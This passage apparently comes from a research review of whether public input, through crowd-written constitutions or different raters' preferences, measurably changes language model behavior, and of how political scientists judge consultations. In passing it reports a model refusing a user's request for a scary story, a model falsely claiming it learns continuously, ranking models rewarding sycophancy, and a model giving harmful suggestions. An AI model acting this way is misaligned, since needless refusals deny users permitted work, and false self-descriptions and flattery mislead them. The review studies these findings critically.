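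Training both models on the same prompts caused a more lasting problem, because a principle can influence training only when the two answers being compared differ in a way that the principle covers. A principle about disability, for example, has little effect if few prompts raise the subject. The announcement calls the use of one set of prompts "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to it. But if each model had been trained on different prompts, the researchers could not have attributed a difference in behavior to the constitutions alone. A better design would combine prompts relevant to either constitution and train both models on the whole set.

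### What the tests found

The two models performed nearly identically in general knowledge and mathematics. To compare helpfulness and harmlessness, human raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers converted these choices to Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players, with Claude Instant 1.2 set at zero.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
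|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues label the last row inconsistently. In their results table they call the measure "harmfulness", which would make the public model the safer one. In the text they call it harmlessness, but then interpret the gap as meaning that people found the standard model slightly more "helpful". The measure is most likely harmlessness, because a higher Elo score means that raters chose the model more often. If so, the standard model was slightly more harmless. They describe this gap as only just statistically significant, while the earlier announcement reported no significant difference. The gap is small either way, since 22 points on the usual Elo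 scale correspond to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that describes a situation and then asks a question the description doesn't answer. Such a test might say that a teenager and a pensioner asked for help with a computer, then ask which of them was bad with technology. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. The public model had a lower bias score than the standard model in all nine categories, such as age, disability and physical appearance. The announcement calls the difference "clear but small". The reduction was especially large for disability, and the researchers thought the public's emphasis on accessibility might explain this.

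A single general habit could have lowered the public model's bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, because all nine scores come from the same pair of models. The result is therefore weaker evidence than nine independent coin tosses all favoring the public model, which would happen by chance only once in 512 tries. Results from OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum, suggest what that habit might be. The constitution made no measurable difference to which political groups the model resembled most, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. A model that answers "I can't tell" more often would also do better on BBQ in every category. The public's principles about impartiality may therefore explain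 the lower bias just as well as the principle about disability does.

### Moon landings and scary stories

The researchers also asked both models individual questions, including whether the moon landing was fake. The public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model replied that it had no view on such "controversial claims". Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the public's emphasis on objectivity, and found that the public model more often answered controversial questions that had a factual answer.

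However, both constitutions discourage conspiracy theories. The standard one also favors responses that don't imply the model has opinions, which could lead a model to treat a question of fact as a matter of opinion. The public constitution lacks this rule, which may partly explain why the model trained on it gave the better answer about the moon.

The most direct link between participants' input and the model's behavior appears in the responses to a request for a very scary story about death. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", which matches nothing in the standard constitution or the organizers' starter statements. The public model declined to write the story, while the standard model began one about a girl alone in a house at night. This looks like an effect of something a participant wrote. It is doubtful that participants wanted this result, because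 people who vote for a less scary AI may be thinking of threats or unsettling behavior, not horror fiction that a user has asked for.

Following the public's principles could also make an answer less accurate. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model correctly said its knowledge came from its training and did not change with new information. The public constitution favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", so the false claim may have scored well. Several other public principles call for truthfulness, but the constitution had no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

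In another probe, the researchers quoted a principle about avoiding giving information without high confidence that it is valid, and asked each model whether it agreed. The public model said it agreed that accurate, well-evidenced information should be a high priority, while the standard model said that it did not have principles in that sense. The researchers count this as a difference in line with the constitutions. But the public model also objected to the principle, warning that withholding or qualifying information because of lower confidence could limit transparency. The principle itself began as one of the organizers' starters, and the question didn't test whether either model followed it.

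These examples illustrate differences but can't measure them. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they expected the models to answer differently, and the published examples come from prompts where the models did. The paper says one model gave some kinds of answer more often than the other, but it gives no rates. The researchers could have measured those rates by fixing the prompts in advance and scoring many answers blind.

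### How good a counterfactual test was it?

The researchers changed only the constitution and held the rest of the training recipe constant, so the differences between the models can't have come from new data or a product change, as they could in a comparison of successive releases. But the researchers trained only one model per constitution, so the differences could still have come from run-to-run variation. Sharing a random seed doesn't rule this out, because the training runs diverge once the constitutions lead the judge to different choices, and chance can then affect each run differently.

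The texts differ in form as well as content. The standard constitution's principles are longer and denser, and the word "harmless" appears six times. Training applies the principles to individual comparisons, so a repeated idea can affect more of them than an idea that appears once. The organizers removed such repetition from the public text. A placebo arm could have tested whether the difference in form mattered, for example by training a model on Anthropic's ideas rewritten in the public constitution's shorter style. If that model's bias score had also fallen, the wording would have been a better explanation than the public's values.

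The most serious limitation for judging the public's influence is that the researchers never varied the public input. They compared the public's constitution with Anthropic's, which shows, at most, that replacing Anthropic's constitution changes the model. It doesn't show that different votes would have produced a different model.

Anyone can now test part of that, because the researchers published the votes and the code they used to process them. A tester could build separate constitutions from the larger and smaller groups' votes, or reverse the votes on some statements, then train several open-weight models on each constitution. The constitution would probably change mainly when opinion shifted a lot, or when it shifted on statements near the cutoff. For example, a statement with 95% support in each group scores 0.90. If support fell to 86% in both groups, the statement would still score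 0.74 and pass the original cutoff, so the constitution would stay the same.

The researchers say they had no direct measure of how well the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, observed that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle. CIP called the project a success because the public model was less biased and otherwise performed about as well. That is a fair claim about feasibility, since a thousand people with no special training helped produce a constitution and the model trained on it worked. Showing that the model did what those people wanted would require tests based on their 75 principles, and most of the tests the researchers used were unrelated to those principles.

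### Later experiments with different constitutions

Earlier research gave some reason to expect a small effect. In the 2022 paper that introduced Constitutional AI, Anthropic researchers varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. That first constitution had fewer than 350 words, according to Beltoft and colleagues, and its creators chose the principles ad hoc for research purposes. *C3AI* summarizes a later finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, while specific principles helped steer finer details of behavior. Two constitutions that share general values may therefore produce models that have similar overall safety scores but behave differently on specific subjects.

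An experiment at Duke University found a much larger difference. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained the model Mistral-7B on two constitutions of ten principles each. Both were based on ordinary people's input but were developed using different methods.

The first constitution came from records of which of two answers people preferred. A language model guessed at principles that could explain the choices, and such guesses can easily be wrong. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. The choice seems to favor detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter answer sounded a little snarky and dismissive.

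The researchers took half of the second constitution's principles from written explanations like this one and half from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of the survey responses but only 2.5% of the explanations. For fairness, the figures were 11.5% and 0.7%. A likely reason is that people comparing two acceptable answers to an everyday question rarely have reason to mention danger or discrimination.

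The resulting models performed almost identically on standard tests, scoring 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU and nearly the same on BBQ, which measures bias. The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the constitution inferred from choices alone made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the model whose constitution drew on explanations and survey responses. The second model also redirected users or tried to reduce harm in 75% of its answers, compared with 37% for the first.

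This result changes how to interpret the near-ties in Collective Constitutional AI. If Bell and colleagues had used only MMLU and BBQ, they would have concluded that the choice of constitution hardly mattered. The difference appeared on the harmful prompts because they covered a subject on which the two constitutions differed. The bias test found a difference between Anthropic's two models but not between Bell and colleagues' models, so richer public input doesn't automatically lower bias scores.

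The experiment comes closer than Anthropic's to varying the input, but it doesn't isolate people's opinions. The two constitutions also differed in their sources, in the use of written reasons, and in how a program grouped and selected principles. Two people classified an initial sample of answers, and one person classified each remaining answer. The researchers appear to have trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the 26-point gap could be run-to-run variation, although the gap is too large to be explained by which 100 prompts they chose.

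Some effects appear on only a few dimensions. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten language models on medical ethics under four different constitutions, including one associated with the World Health Organization. Scores for beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed under any constitution. Scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. An average over all the principles would have hidden part of this effect. The helpfulness ratings in Anthropic's experiment may also have hidden an effect, because both models started from the same feedback on helpfulness and perhaps had little room to differ.

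The model that interprets a constitution can matter as much as the wording. Gaebler and colleagues, whose experiment with reweighted constitutional items appears above, had three open-weight models rank answers according to Claude's constitution, then calculated which behaviors the rankings rewarded. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the rankings by Google's Gemma rewarded it. Those by Alibaba's Qwen were roughly neutral, and those by OpenAI's GPT-OSS penalized it. A public principle against flattery could therefore be included in a constitution word for word and still have no effect, or the opposite effect, because the ranking model's own tendencies outweigh the text.

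Gaebler and colleagues could correct the problem because their method gives each behavior a visible weight. When they increased the penalty for sycophancy, all three models became less inclined to rate a text higher because the user said they liked it, even for types of text not in the training data. As they raised the reward for helpfulness in steps, the models became more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. A consultation that asks only whether an AI should be helpful and harmless, which nearly everyone supports, leaves this trade-off to the developer. Asking people how much of one they would give up for the other would be harder, but the developer could turn the answers directly into a weight.

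### The public principle that reached Claude

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added a principle from the 2023 consultation, Collective Constitutional AI, to the constitution for its commercial model Claude. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

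This is an unusually clear case of uptake. The disability principle came from three Polis statements, none of which was a starter statement, and none of Anthropic's 58 principles mentioned disability. Anthropic is very unlikely to have been about to add it anyway, although staff or users might have suggested a similar idea later. It was also only one principle out of 75, and Anthropic chose which one to adopt.

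Anthropic says that adding the disability principle lowered stereotype bias, but the evidence for that is weaker. The 2023 experiment changed all the principles together, so it can't show the effect of the disability principle alone. The model could also have gotten the same scores by being more willing to say "I can't tell". The sections on Claude 3's training that describe the change don't compare models trained with and without the principle. That comparison would be one of the easiest tests of public input for a developer to run, because the two constitutions would differ by only one sentence.

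The disability access principle no longer exists in the form Claude 3 learned. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document, saying that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" (Fortune, 2026). Beltoft and colleagues compared the 2023 and 2026 constitutions and found that the new one keeps explicit prohibitions only for extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and states its other values broadly, with arguments for each. Disability access is not among the prohibitions they list. A general commitment to fair treatment may still cover it. But Anthropic's constitution already contained such commitments before the consultation, so their presence now would not show that the public's contribution had survived.

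Beltoft and colleagues regard the change as a step backward for accountability. The 2023 list named outside sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the new document relies on its own arguments. Others may prefer a text that gives reasons, since readers can dispute a reason more easily than a bare rule, but the change makes public influence harder to trace. Beltoft and colleagues recommend recording a source for every statement in a constitution. A reader could then check whether any sentence in Claude's current constitution came from the 2023 participants, and a tester would know which sentence to remove.

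## Does it matter whose preferences a model is trained on?

People can also shape a model by ranking its answers instead of writing rules. With rankings, the closest equivalent to editing a rule is changing who ranks the answers. A tester trains one model on one group's rankings and a second on another group's, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two models.

Researchers have made several comparisons of models trained on different people's preferences. The models behave differently, but the differences are mostly small, and some may have little to do with what those people wanted.

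### How changing the raters differs from changing the rules

It is easy to read two constitutions and see where they differ, but two sets of rankings may differ in thousands of places, and each difference shows only that somebody preferred one answer to another. Clifford and colleagues derived lists of principles from such rankings, and their results give one measure of how much remains hidden. A model that applied a list to new pairs of answers picked the one people had preferred 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Refining the principles raised this only to 65.5%. Some of the choices the model missed were probably careless, but the lists must also have left out much of what the raters cared about.

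Collecting preferences from different people doesn't guarantee different preferences. If women and men rank the same answers in the same order, a model trained on women's rankings should match one trained on men's, even if training is highly responsive to rankings. The tester therefore needs to know how much the two groups' rankings differ before drawing conclusions from a comparison of the models.

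Few public preference datasets record who the raters were. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the main exception. It links the profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries, including census-matched samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, to their ratings in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations are about values or controversial issues. However, only one person rated the answers to each prompt, so a tester who swaps one group of PRISM raters for another also swaps the conversations.

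### A panel chosen by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test whether a more representative set of raters produces a different model. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then drew a panel of 145 raters, the largest that could meet the quotas. The lottery gave the people least likely to be picked the best chance the quotas allowed.

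They trained one model only on the panel's preferences. For a second model they kept all 1,394 usable raters and weighted each by their chance of selection in the lottery. The two schemes are closely related. If *Lᵢ* is the model's average error on rater *i*'s comparisons, *πᵢ* is that rater's chance of selection and *k* is the size of the panel, then

average training error over all possible panels = (1/*k*) Σ *πᵢLᵢ*

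The weighted scheme minimizes the right-hand side, so weighting is equivalent to training on the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn.

The researchers trained one more model on data from all the raters without weighting them, and another on PRISM's own US sample. They started from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had no earlier chatbot training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a reward model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Every model got the same number of training steps, so smaller datasets were repeated more often.

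To compare the models, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 public principles from Collective Constitutional AI, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the models' answers to each question by how well they fitted the principle. It ranked them five times per question, shuffling the answers each time. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Passes through the data (approx.) | Average number of the other four models beaten |
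|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat the unweighted model in only 52.0%. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the advantage of the representative schemes grew with size.

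Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters move a model toward the values of a representative public, but their own equation gives a reason for doubt. In that equation, weighting aims at the average of all such panels, so if representativeness produced the panel's advantage, weighting should have produced a similar one. Weighting produced a lead of 2 points over an even split, compared with nearly 12 for the panel. The equation concerns training error, not behavior, so the two results need not match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that something else helped the panel's model. Even the 2 points may not come from demographics, because weighting also stopped people who rated many answers from counting for more than those who rated few.

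Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, yet the model trained on the panel beat the one trained on the US sample in 57.6% of comparisons. Sana and colleagues suggest that this is because their lottery covers rare combinations of traits better than the US sample does. These 145 people may also have happened to have clearer preferences or more useful conversations. The researchers drew one panel and report no repeat runs with different seeds. Their narrow confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so the intervals don't show how much the result would vary with another panel.

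The researchers checked whether the models with less data had simply changed more during training. They cut training for the panel and US-sample models by about 40%, so that these models changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. They did not compare these results with models trained on 145 raters picked at random, without quotas. If those models also beat the one trained on everybody, the advantage would come from using a small group rather than a representative one.

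### What an AI judge can and can't establish

One advantage of using GPT-5.2 as the judge is that it applied the same standard to all five models, across far more answers than a panel of people could easily read. It was also fairly consistent, as any two of its rankings of the same answers put about 89% of the pairs in the same order. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models' answers differed in ways GPT-5.2 could detect.

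The judge's rankings were consistent, but they may not reflect what the public meant. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and ranked the answers, and no person checked whether its rankings matched what the Americans behind the principles would have chosen. Another judge might have produced a different order, since Clifford and colleagues found that two models often disagree about which answer a principle favors. The judge also slightly favored length, ranking the longer of two answers higher 53.7% of the time. This bias is too weak to explain the panel's lead, but it is larger than the 2-point advantage from weighting, which could disappear if the weighted model's answers were a little shorter.

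The judge also cannot tell why an answer is better. The models had to learn ordinary conversation from the same preference data that was supposed to teach them values. An answer that is clearer or stays on topic will probably also look more honest, helpful and respectful. A tester could separate the effects of fluency and values by having people rate the answers for fluency alone, then checking whether the panel's model still wins among equally fluent answers.

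### Separate models for separate groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of different conversations by having everyone rate answers from one pool. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to questions about gender and rated them on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers varied a lot because they came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed 85% of the time.

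The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of liberals and conservatives, White and Black participants, and women and men, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini scored the new models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | Difference between the trained models |
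|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware | Liberal model 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black | Black participants had 44% higher odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware | White model 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |
| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of rating an answer as more toxic | Women's model 0.035 lower on toxicity |

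In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Liberals, for example, were less likely to rate an answer as emotionally aware, and the model trained on their ratings scored higher on emotional awareness. This is what one would expect if the ratings were having an effect. The effects were also limited to the quality being rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings, for instance, didn't differ detectably in emotional awareness, which makes it less likely that one model had simply improved overall.

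But the scores depended on GPT-4o-mini's judgment. It might have given low marks for emotional awareness to answers that seemed considerate to the Black or conservative participants whose ratings shaped them. Ali and colleagues compared its scoring with that of two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't address the problem. A better check would be to have members of each group rate both models. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the training would have passed on that group's preferences.

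Ali and colleagues don't report any repeat runs with different seeds. They found the effects across seven models, which partly makes up for this because an accident in one training run is unlikely to recur in the others. But all seven models learned from the same ratings, so an unusual sample of people could have affected them all. Only 138 participants were Black, and with five answers each they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

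The researchers' method of combining ratings affected the models more than whose ratings they used. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. Keeping only the majority's verdict on each answer lowered it by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous verdicts lowered it by 0.039. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the effect could instead come from the amount of data, because a majority vote turns several ratings into one and a rule of unanimity discards most of the answers.

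As in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of the change from the untrained models came from the training itself, regardless of who gave the ratings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A model fine-tuned on coastal sports preferences and another fine-tuned on southern ones both moved away from the original model's answers to political questions, but they ended up resembling each other.

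### When the answers on offer are too alike

People can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and a model gives four secular replies. A religious rater who wanted some mention of faith can only pick the best of the four, and that choice will teach the model about tone or length instead.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who differed widely over whether answers should lean traditional or secular, and whether they should stress security or self-expression. Nearly all of the 21 language models they tested leaned secular and toward self-expression when answering in English. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

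They then tested whether training on such answers could teach a model different values. They took the opening prompts from PRISM's conversations and had GPT-4o choose, from each set of answers, the one closest to a given value, as if every rater were, for example, strongly traditional. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more than the untrained ones only about half the time, close to chance. The researchers then had a single model write four answers "that represent diverse values" and repeated the training. This raised the rate to about 70% to 90%.

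This result limits how much any new set of raters could change a model trained on PRISM's answers. If unanimous raters can't teach a model traditional values from those answers, a somewhat more traditional panel can't either. Answers later in PRISM's conversations probably offer even less choice, because they all came from the model the participant preferred at the start. The panel in Sana and colleagues' experiment may therefore have mostly affected its model's style and general quality. The limit applies to the values that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the answers may have differed more in other ways, such as how cautious they were.

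### When values are already set

The timing of preference training can also limit its effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested Llama and Qwen models during training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early and strongly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a different dataset made it more supportive of immigration instead. Neither dataset's creators intended to teach a view on immigration.

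Preference training on two popular datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. Their explanation, which resembles the one for PRISM, is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style.

To test it, they wrote their own data with a clear difference in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a model produced one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one arm of the experiment, the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other arm the researchers reversed every label. Apart from using invented preferences, this is close to the reversed-input arm of a counterfactual test, and the results depended heavily on the training method:

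- With PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the reversal had almost no effect. The probability of a supportive answer on immigration changed by 0.00 in one arm and −0.02 in the other. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed more change.
- With DPO, preferring the supportive answers raised their probability by 0.53. Preferring the opposing answers moved the model only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance.
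- With SimPO, a relative of DPO that stops pushing once the preferred answer is far enough ahead, support rose by only 0.15 when the supportive answers were preferred.

A developer could therefore collect strongly opposed preferences from two groups and end up with nearly identical models because of a single training setting. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to this, since Liu and colleagues used GRPO to change a model's political leanings considerably when the training questions were political.

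The pretrained model also affects the result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. When scoring one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama tended to favor words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. Closing most of this gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. The panel in Sana and colleagues' experiment supplied 5,737 comparisons. That experiment used a different training method, so the 100,000 figure doesn't apply directly, but the results still depended on what the Llama models had already learned as well as on the raters' preferences. A test on only one model family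 may therefore not predict how the same raters' preferences would change another.

### When the majority outweighs everyone else

Standard preference training also combines everyone's choices into one signal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as aiming at average preferences, which obscures differences between groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had warned that standard methods might narrow the range of views a model expresses.

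A simplified calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a share *p* of raters prefers the first. In theory, DPO with the setting that Sana and colleagues used would end with the model giving the first answer this often:

*p*¹⁰ / (*p*¹⁰ + (1 − *p*)¹⁰)

If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the model ends up giving it 98% of the time. If support rises to 70%, the model gives it more than 99.9% of the time, so a 10-point shift in opinion has almost no visible effect. If support falls to 40%, the model gives it only 2% of the time. Real training doesn't push models nearly this far, but the pattern explains why the public may have most of its influence on questions where opinion is nearly evenly split.

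Changing the mix of raters usually moves the average preference only slightly. For example, if 80% of a group prefers an answer that 50% of everyone else prefers, increasing that group from 20% to 30% of the raters raises overall support from 56% to 59%. The majority still prefers the same answer, so the model may behave much as before even though the group's weight has grown by half.

### A fairer comparison of raters

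None of these experiments is a complete test of responsiveness. Sana and colleagues changed whose preferences were used but did not directly change the preferences, and they never measured how far the panel's tastes differed from everyone else's. Ali and colleagues measured the difference between groups but had only one set of ratings for each group. Bhatia and colleagues used the most direct method, reversing the preferences, but no member of the public had expressed those preferences.

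A tester could have every group rate the same answers, written to differ in values, and record how often the groups disagreed. Training several models on each group's ratings would show how much behavior varies from run to run. Dividing the difference in behavior between the groups' models by the difference in ratings would give the slope, which is how much behavior changes for a given difference in ratings.

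Changing whose ratings a model is trained on adds random variation that changing a constitution doesn't. Two random halves of the same group will rate somewhat differently, so models trained on each half will differ even if the seed has no effect. These halves can serve as the placebo arms. If models trained on women's and men's ratings differ no more than models trained on the ratings of two random halves of the women, the test has found no effect of gender. Drawing new halves or new panels several times would show how much the result depends on the particular people chosen.

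Zhang and colleagues have released a dataset suitable for testing whether it matters whose preferences a model is trained on. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, using answers deliberately written to vary in values. At least 10 people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a tester could often change the raters while keeping the prompts and answers the same. A tester could also keep the same people and reverse their choices on one subject, which comes closer to testing whether a model would have changed if the public had said something else.

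## How do researchers judge whether a consultation changed policy?

Governments consulted the public long before AI developers did, and political scientists have often tried to find out whether those consultations changed policy. They can't usually run the same decision twice with different public input, so they mostly study the documents that a consultation leaves behind. Anyone who searches an AI constitution or the Model Spec for ideas that came from the public uses the same method and can make the same mistakes.

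### Matching proposals with policy

Researchers usually take each proposal citizens made and look for it in the policy that followed. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, calls this the congruency approach. A proposal counts as adopted if the policy repeats it or shares its intent. Researchers can do this at a desk, which lets them compare many consultations. But a match doesn't show that the citizens influenced the policy, because lobbyists, political parties or officials may have wanted the same thing.

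Vrydagh tried several versions of the method on one case. In October and November 2017, 40 randomly selected residents of the Brussels region spent four days in the regional parliament discussing what kind of neighborhood they wanted to live in by 2030 and how they wanted to get around. They heard from experts and wrote a resolution with 74 ideas. The parliament sent these to the minister for mobility, and the region's transport administration and its consultants drew on them when drafting a ten-year plan called Good Move. The government approved a first version in April 2019 and the final one in March 2020.

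In a yes-or-no count, 48 of the 74 ideas (64.9%) matched something in the first version of the plan, but some of these matches were only partial. The panel wanted trees to replace parking spaces, and the plan mentioned the idea but gave no target and no means of achieving it. The panel also wanted the police to pay more attention to road safety in general, but the plan offered only a small bicycle unit. When Vrydagh counted partial matches separately, 32 ideas (43.2%) matched fully and 16 (21.6%) partly, so a third of the 48 matches were partial.

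The choice of document also changed the result. In the final version of the plan, the number of ideas with a match rose to 55 (74.3%). Officials told Vrydagh that the panel was unlikely to have gained influence over the intervening year, because the late negotiations were about technical details and left the plan's principles alone. The final version had a longer section explaining its motives, which gave the panel's ideas more text to match. Similarly, Anthropic's long 2026 constitution would probably match more of the public's ideas than its earlier list of 58 principles did, even if nobody at the company had read those ideas.

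### Five kinds of influence

A match is more informative if the researcher knows what the decision-makers wanted before the consultation. Vrydagh compared each of the panel's ideas with two documents from 2014, the regional government's coalition agreement and the manifesto of the minister's party. He distinguishes five kinds of influence. To see how they would apply to an AI rule document, suppose a developer's draft says that its chatbot should admit when it is unsure, give its own views on contested questions, and remind users every hour to take a break.

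- Continuous influence means that the idea was already on the agenda. Participants ask the chatbot to admit when it is unsure, and the rule stays.
- Enriching influence adds something small to an existing plan. Participants ask the chatbot to say how unsure it is as well, and the developer adds this.
- Innovating influence brings in something the agenda did not contain. Participants ask for a rule on talking to people who have recently been bereaved, and the developer writes one.
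- Shifting influence reverses the course of a policy. Participants object to the chatbot giving its views, and the developer tells it to keep them to itself.
- Inhibiting influence makes the decision-makers abandon a plan. Participants dislike the hourly reminders, and the developer drops them.

The first kind is better described as agreement than influence, because the rule about admitting uncertainty would have been there anyway. Inhibiting influence, the last kind on the list, can be considerable and still leave nothing in the final document that a text search could find.

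In Brussels, Vrydagh found only the first three kinds. The table shows what happened to the ideas in the first version of the plan.

| Relation to the earlier agenda | Ideas | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already on it (continuous) | 31 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| On it, with an addition (enriching) | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New (innovating) | 30 | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The government fully adopted 65% of the ideas it already held but 23% of the new ones. The plan took up two thirds of the citizens' ideas, but only seven ideas, or 9.5% of the total, were both new and fully adopted. Those seven are the only evidence that citizens added anything to the plan's content.

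Even seven may be too many. An idea counted as new if it was missing from the two 2014 documents, but the civil servants who wrote the plan don't publish their own agenda and may have had the idea already. The transport administration had also presented its main policy directions to the panel, so some of the agreement between the panel and the plan may have come from officials persuading citizens.

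An AI developer could avoid some of this uncertainty by giving its draft rules to an outsider before reading any responses. Anyone could then sort the public's ideas into the five kinds without guessing what the staff had in mind. Staff might still have been about to make a change for another reason.

### What the officials remembered

Vrydagh also interviewed seven people who had organized the panel or worked on what followed. The policymakers could not recall learning any new ideas from it. One said, "content-wise I have discovered nothing". This is not very surprising, since they were transport specialists. It suggests that the seven ideas counted as new were missing from the published agenda but already known to the policymakers.

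Yet all seven interviewees said the panel had mattered. People in Brussels were arguing bitterly about cars at the time, and the press was attacking the transport administration. The resolution let officials show that ordinary residents, not just experts and opponents of cars, wanted the reform. According to a member of the minister's cabinet, the minister could point to it and tell hesitant parties that they had misjudged the public. Vrydagh thinks that if the panel had defended the status quo, officials would probably not have dared to propose such an ambitious plan.

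If the cabinet member is right, the panel had much more influence than the count of ideas suggests, because the whole plan depended on which way it answered. That influence would count in a counterfactual test, even though the panel supplied no new content. But the evidence is weak. The interviews took place more than three years after the panel, the people interviewed had been closely involved in it or in the plan, and nobody could observe what would have happened with a different panel. The cabinet member also mentioned a broader change in public opinion, which might have won over the hesitant parties without any panel.

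The interviews also make the partial matches harder to interpret. The panel had asked for a toll on drivers who entered the region but lived outside it. Officials said this would break European law and exempt the many residents who drove short distances, so they favored a charge per kilometer for everyone. The text comparison scored the result as a partial adoption, while the officials thought they had kept the principle and corrected the details. Vrydagh acknowledges that officials can use such legal arguments as a pretext for avoiding a policy they don't want.

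### Which proposals governments pick

The pattern in Brussels, where ideas that suited the government did better, is known as cherry-picking. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for it on a larger scale, in 39 local consultations held in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. These included participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each consultation and kept the 571 whose outcomes they could reliably establish. They used records and 162 interviews to find out whether the local authority had acted on each proposal, rather than looking for the proposals in later documents. If the authority had promised to act on a proposal but never did, they counted it as rejected.

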